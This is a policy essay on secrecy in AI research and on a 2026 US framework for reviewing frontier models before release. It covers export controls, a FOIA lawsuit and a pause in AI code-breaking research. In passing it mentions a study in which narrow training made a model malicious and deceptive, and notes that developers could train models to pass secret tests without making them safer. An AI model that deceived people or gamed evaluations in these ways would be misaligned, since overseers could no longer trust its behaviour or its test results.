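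Nuclear law already raises a similar difficulty. Zhang and Henderson think an AI model's weights might be Restricted Data if users could extract bomb designs from them, even if the model had assembled those designs from public sources. A developer can't easily test for that without knowing which facts the government considers secret. Private conversations with officials might work for a few large laboratories, but Zhang and Henderson want clear thresholds and a regular process for everyone else.

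The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 would apply to the laboratory only if it sought a patent. The government can then order the applicant to keep the invention secret for a year, and can renew the order. The applicant can appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation. Other researchers don't learn what the order covers, so they have no practical way to object. Scher cites this law and the Atomic Energy Act as precedents for a broader system in which high-risk laboratories would submit their results to inspectors before publishing. A committee of the U.S. House of Representatives had already studied invention secrecy, Restricted Data and cryptography together in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

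Export controls would apply to the method if the laboratory sent it abroad or shared it with a foreign employee in the United States. But they generally don't cover technology that is already public, so the laboratory could escape them by publishing, which is what a secrecy rule would be meant to prevent. The government publishes the main rules in the Federal Register, but officials can also send instructions to a single company. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, treats an export control directive of June 2026 as a sign of how much power this gives the government over AI laboratories. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions for court review, though a company can still argue that a rule violates the Constitution, as Bernstein did.

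| | Reaches the private method? | Published? | Based on statute? | Open to comment? | Open to challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | No, unless the government owns or controls it | The order, yes; many guides, no | Only thinly | Not as a requirement | In part, by suing for records |
| Restricted Data law for AI | Yes, from its discovery | The law, yes; detailed guides, perhaps not | Yes | Not under Mark and Scher's plan | Yes, when the government goes to court |
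| Invention secrecy order | Only in a patent application | The law, yes; the order, no | Yes | No | By the inventor, but hardly by anyone else |
| Export controls | Yes, until it is public | The main rules, yes; instructions to one company, not necessarily | Yes | If the agency chooses | Narrowly |

Under existing law, the laboratory could probably publish the method if it avoided government contracts and published before seeking a patent. Only the new statute would clearly forbid publication, which also makes it the law that courts would be most likely to strike down.

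### When the company keeps the secret

The Commission considered two of these four routes, invention secrecy orders and export controls, only where they bore directly on protecting the government's own secrets. It treated trade secrets the same way. Its evidence about overclassification therefore comes from officials marking government documents. Officials might behave differently toward a private laboratory, which can hire lawyers and complain to Congress. But a large company might welcome the government classifying a method that its smaller rivals were about to publish.

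The laboratory in the example might well say nothing, since a method that cuts costs by 90 percent is worth more if competitors don't have it. Barnett and Scher observe that companies already leave a growing share of such methods unpublished for commercial reasons. Under Shils's definitions this is closer to privacy than to secrecy, because the company withholds the information by choice. An engineer who has signed a confidentiality agreement does not have that choice, however, and faces penalties for talking, just as an official does.

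Company secrecy is still less restrictive than a Restricted Data law, which would bind even a university group that discovered the same method independently. A company can also loosen its own restrictions. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, in 2026 Anthropic gave only selected companies access to its Mythos model, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software before criminals could use the model. Anthropic could widen that access without seeking declassification.

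Company secrecy may affect the public in much the same way as government secrecy. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the governance researcher Charlotte Stix argue that it leaves people uninformed about what laboratories are building. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't give anyone a right to a private company's files, and according to an analysis in Lawfare, courts might in some cases protect trade secrets if the government tried to disclose them. Moynihan's argument doesn't cover company secrecy. Someone who cares about an informed public could still reasonably worry about it, but the remedy would be a disclosure law rather than classification reform.

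### What secrecy might gain and lose

The best historical evidence for withholding research comes from 1940, when physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, held back papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One paper contained a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained enough of. Mark and Scher quote a history of classification by Arvin Quist, who thought that the German program might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. Because the physicists withheld their papers voluntarily, the episode is weaker evidence for a law that compels secrecy.

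The limited spread of nuclear weapons since then is harder to interpret. Nine countries have them, and no terrorist group is known to. Secrecy may have helped, but a bomb also requires uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to get. The need for chips creates a similar barrier in AI, though a lower one. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips can provide. Many groups could rediscover ideas like these, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of chips that small. Other innovations help only at large scale, so they might stay secret longer.

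Scher suggests that public knowledge is perhaps several months behind the frontier, which is less than the year or so that the Seitz task force expected a typical technical secret to last in 1970. The gap could widen if the leading laboratories stopped publishing altogether. Even a few months can be valuable if somebody uses the time, as Anthropic meant companies to do with Mythos. But the government might not be able to keep a secret even that long. In 2023, Top Secret assessments of the war in Ukraine turned up on the chat service Discord. A training method would be shorter than those documents and easier to pass on.

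Secrecy does harm safety research, but nobody seems to have measured how much. Mark and Scher themselves cite one example of what outside researchers can contribute. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure computer code could make it malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. The finding concerned training methods, so a broad classification rule might have covered it, but developers needed to know about it to avoid the same mistake. Other groups could check the result because the researchers had published it.

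Legal penalties would also discourage research that remained lawful. Scher informally estimates that making frontier research a crime under an international agreement would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. Supporters of a halt would intend that reduction, but some scientists would also drop permitted work that too closely resembled the forbidden kind. Scher lists this suppression of legitimate research among the main dangers. Barnett and Scher treat the burden of protecting algorithmic secrets, including how much secure facilities slow a project down, as an open question. The older evidence is mostly testimony. Scientists interviewed for The Scientist's *Secret Science In Cold War's Aftermath* disagreed about whether secrecy in science was growing, but most thought the legal basis for classification was due for review.

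The case for keeping weights secret is stronger than the case for classifying methods. A rival can use stolen weights immediately but can't rediscover them by having the same idea, and researchers can often study a model's behavior without owning a copy. Some safety work does need the weights, but a company can give selected outsiders access to them. Training methods are more likely to reach rivals even if they are kept secret, and safety researchers outside the company have more need to read about them. If Congress decided to restrict a few especially dangerous methods, orders that expired after a year unless officials renewed them would fit this evidence better than a Restricted Data law, which would keep a method secret until officials acted to release it.

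## Unpublished US rules for frontier models in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which AI companies can give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it. The order applies only to "covered" models, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) identifies using classified tests. On paper, taking part is voluntary, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement," as the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy noted in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

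A group of agencies led by the NSA had until about the start of August to write a framework containing the details. The government began intervening in releases before the group finished.

### A shutdown, a delay and a framework

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and the cybersecurity model Mythos 5. Customers who depended on them had no warning. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling concerns about Fable 5, which the official said had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing the national security concerns, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.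 Anthropic needed the department's permission to reactivate the models, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. It restored them on July 1, after 19 days.

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected users for about two weeks at the government's request. De Mooy argues that this exposed gaps in the 30-day limit, because nobody had defined when the 30 days began, what could extend them or what happened when they ended. By early August, roughly 100 organizations had early access to frontier models, and the government had not published its criteria for approving them.

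Within days of the order, the administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments. The public was therefore learning less about the models as the government became more involved in releasing them.

The White House said it finished the framework on August 1. It described the document only in general terms and kept the text secret.

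### What the lawsuit produced

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit legal group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In its complaint, the group described a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

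Two weeks later the White House science office handed over 132 pages with nearly everything redacted. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, made the pages public. He wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they showed little except that Michael Kratsios, the head of the office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

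The group then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration nevertheless declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director listed 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. The news site Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's list:

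- The framework itself, seven pages dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models." The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the exemption for privileged internal communications.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order from May, with discussion of legal authority between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government cited the exemption for internal communications.
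- Twenty-eight messages to AI laboratories, 46 pages in all, naming the "trusted partners" who could use a covered model before release. The government cited national security, the 2015 law and commercial confidentiality, because it had drawn the names from the laboratories' customer lists.

Some of these grounds are stronger than others. A company's customer list is a normal commercial secret. The exemption for internal communications is a weaker reason to withhold the framework. Since a 1975 Supreme Court decision, courts have generally not let agencies use the privilege for internal deliberations to hide a policy they have already adopted. But the government also claimed a privilege for presidential communications, and judges rarely overrule decisions to withhold records on national security grounds.

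The national security claim is very broad. Officials wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage," a phrase that matches none of the three classification levels, and that they could not separate any part for release. The framework is only seven pages long, which leaves little room for detailed test methods, so much of it probably concerns procedure. It is hard to see why every sentence about procedure would be dangerous. A judge could check the claim by reading the framework in private, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's claims when it reported on them in early November.

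### The pause in code-breaking research

During the lawsuit, the NSA was privately dealing with a more urgent problem. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results, as VandeHei reported for Axios in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026).

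The public learned of the problem over one confusing week. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, the newer standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was impractical. On Wednesday the NSA urged everyone to move to those standards immediately, and eight technology companies backed it. A separate government statement that day denied any "immediate and widespread threat." Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts had trouble judging the danger.

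On Saturday OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses, while testing unreleased models, in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and had nothing to do with Monday's attack. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when." They were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and were making it harder to use their models to develop new attacks.

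A day later Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much broader restrictions. Two anonymous sources in its story, reprinted as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that people in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, that the NSA might see any significant code-breaking result first, and that companies might have to limit what their customers could do. The agency had shared the proposed rules with AI companies. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant them to be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or who would enforce them.

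The accounts of the pause also differ. The Reuters sources said that all three companies had stopped, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether all three had. Anthropic made its November 30 announcement during its reported pause, so either the company had finished that research earlier or the pause did not cover post-quantum encryption.

### What the secrecy bought

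There is a good case for keeping the weaknesses themselves secret. Replacing encryption takes time, so publishing a method of attack would help criminals before most organizations had repaired their systems. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which had known about the weaknesses for longer than almost anyone, did not expect to finish moving their own systems to new encryption until the first half of 2027. To VandeHei, the government's handling of the matter "seems like smart, proactive thinking." Events partly support this view, since the companies came forward themselves and the NSA issued its public warning sooner than they had expected.

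The warning also shows that officials can reveal a danger without revealing how to exploit it. People learned that some encryption was weaker than experts had thought and what to replace it with, but not how to attack it. Before December 2, they did not know there was a problem to ask about. That delay was harmful because adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the NSA itself warned of this. An organization that starts upgrading in December can't protect messages that someone copied in September. The companies are withholding the dates of the discoveries, so it is hard to say whether an earlier warning was possible.

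Stopping research is harder to justify than withholding results. OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention a pause in their statement, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies' own experience supports her argument. Both found weaknesses independently within a few months, so a third laboratory with comparable models could probably do so too. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that nobody could "maintain a monopoly over math." One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones.

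These objections are strong against a long pause but weaker against a short one. A few weeks might be enough to tighten security around the models or to warn the operators of critical systems. Much also depends on whether Chinese laboratories are looking for the same weaknesses and have enough computing power to find them, which nobody has shown publicly.

A clearance rule would last longer and exclude more people. American AI companies employ many foreign experts, and the other Reuters source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work once the government classified it. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry leaders and independent experts argued such controls would damage national security. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disagreed at least in part. He called code-breaking research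 a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees what, and when.

The NSA also breaks codes, so if it gets a first look, it may sometimes prefer to use a weakness rather than have people fix it. Its quick warning in December is evidence against that in this case, but a permanent rule would need some outside check on how long the agency could keep a discovery to itself.

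### The framework and the requests as rules

The framework does poorly on the four questions drawn from Moynihan's history of regulation: whether a rule is published, rests on a statute, was open to comment and can be challenged. Anyone can read the executive order, but not the seven pages that put it into practice. The government has identified no statute that authorizes the review, and it is withholding the record it says covers its legal authority. It published no draft for comment, although it may have consulted companies privately. Protect Democracy can challenge the secrecy in court, but that is different from challenging the rules. No one has published a way for a developer to appeal a decision about its model.

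The NSA has published neither its request to pause nor its proposed rules, and the public learned of both from journalists. Nobody has reported what legal authority the agency would use. Ordinary classification does not cover the companies' own research, so a binding clearance rule would probably need a new statute or an ambitious use of export controls. AI companies have seen the proposals and can object to them, but university cryptographers and foreign researchers have not had that chance. A company can refuse a request but can hardly appeal one, because officially there is no decision to overturn.

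Regulators often talk to companies before they publish a proposed rule, so the NSA's private drafts are not improper in themselves. The problem is that the pause took effect before any rule was published. If the sources are right, Anthropic had been observing the restriction for nearly two months before the public heard of it.

### What the government could publish

The strongest reason for keeping the framework secret is to protect the tests. A developer who knew the exact questions could train a model to pass them without making it any safer, and an attacker could learn which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous. Neither would gain much from knowing how long a review may last or where a company can appeal. Keeping these rules secret mostly makes it harder for companies to plan and for outsiders to object.

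De Mooy accepts this distinction. She thinks that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. She cites the export control system as a precedent. For decades it published thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. She proposes that officials publish the kinds of capability that bring a model under review and the standard of evidence they apply, so that a developer could predict before training ended whether its model was covered.

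Such a prediction is difficult because developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it. The amount of computation used in training is easier to predict. Earlier American proposals set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. De Mooy would allow such a threshold as a first screen but not as a measure of danger, since a small amount of additional training can make a model far more capable without pushing it over the threshold. The government could publish the threshold and keep the accompanying tests classified.

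She also wants a maximum review period, after which a company could release its model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. This is her most debatable proposal, because officials might run out of time to review a dangerous model. But the June shutdown shows that they have a power they could use in that case, and having to name it would discourage them from delaying a model indefinitely. Every review would end in one of a few defined outcomes. The developer would receive written reasons, with narrow redactions for security, and could appeal to a different government authority.

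De Mooy proposes publishing yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided, and giving the public prompt notice of any restriction. These disclosures would not reveal any test questions. Officials who failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could send the whole scheme back to Congress for renewal.

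In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Adam Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents a company from sharing a model with foreign governments. A company that wanted an allied government to test its model would need to know the answer to the last question before sending the model.

The government should compromise on the list of trusted partners, perhaps by keeping customers' names confidential but publishing the criteria for choosing them. Early access to a frontier model is valuable, and Allen points to the administration's record of setting companies against one another for favorable treatment. The released records contain no evidence that officials have chosen partners for political reasons. But without published criteria, outsiders have no good way to check, and honest officials would struggle to rebut the accusation.

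### Whether a voluntary scheme is regulation

As the administration describes it, the framework contains no commands or penalties. If companies really can decline to take part without consequences, the complaint about secret regulation is much weaker. Companies also have their own reasons to take part. They reported the encryption weaknesses to the government themselves, and a firm might want to tell customers that its model passed a government review.

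The June shutdown is the main evidence that declining a 30-day review would have consequences. Commerce made Anthropic withdraw two products, and the official who explained the decision cited lost trust as well as the concerns about Fable 5. Any company deciding whether to accept a review now knows that losing the government's trust can lead to a forced withdrawal. That risk helps make sense of OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6, though the company may also have had safety reasons.

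The shutdown shows that the government can force a company to withdraw a model, but not that it would do so merely because the company had declined to take part in the framework. It doesn't prove that the framework is compulsory, since it happened seven weeks before the framework existed, under a different legal power, and no official has said publicly that Anthropic's offense was refusing a review.

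Later reports make the scheme look more like licensing, and Conner also calls it that. According to VandeHei, the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models resembles "a secret regulatory regime." He does not name the models or say how the government stopped them. "Rejected" is accurate if companies withdrew the models because they expected export controls, but it may be too strong if they did so after a frank conversation about risks.

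The review is hard to regard as voluntary for Anthropic, because the government has shown that it can and will take the company's products off the market. It is less clear whether the review is voluntary for companies that have not faced such an order. The framework may state what happens to a developer that declines a review. If it promises no consequences, the administration could publish that passage without helping an attacker.
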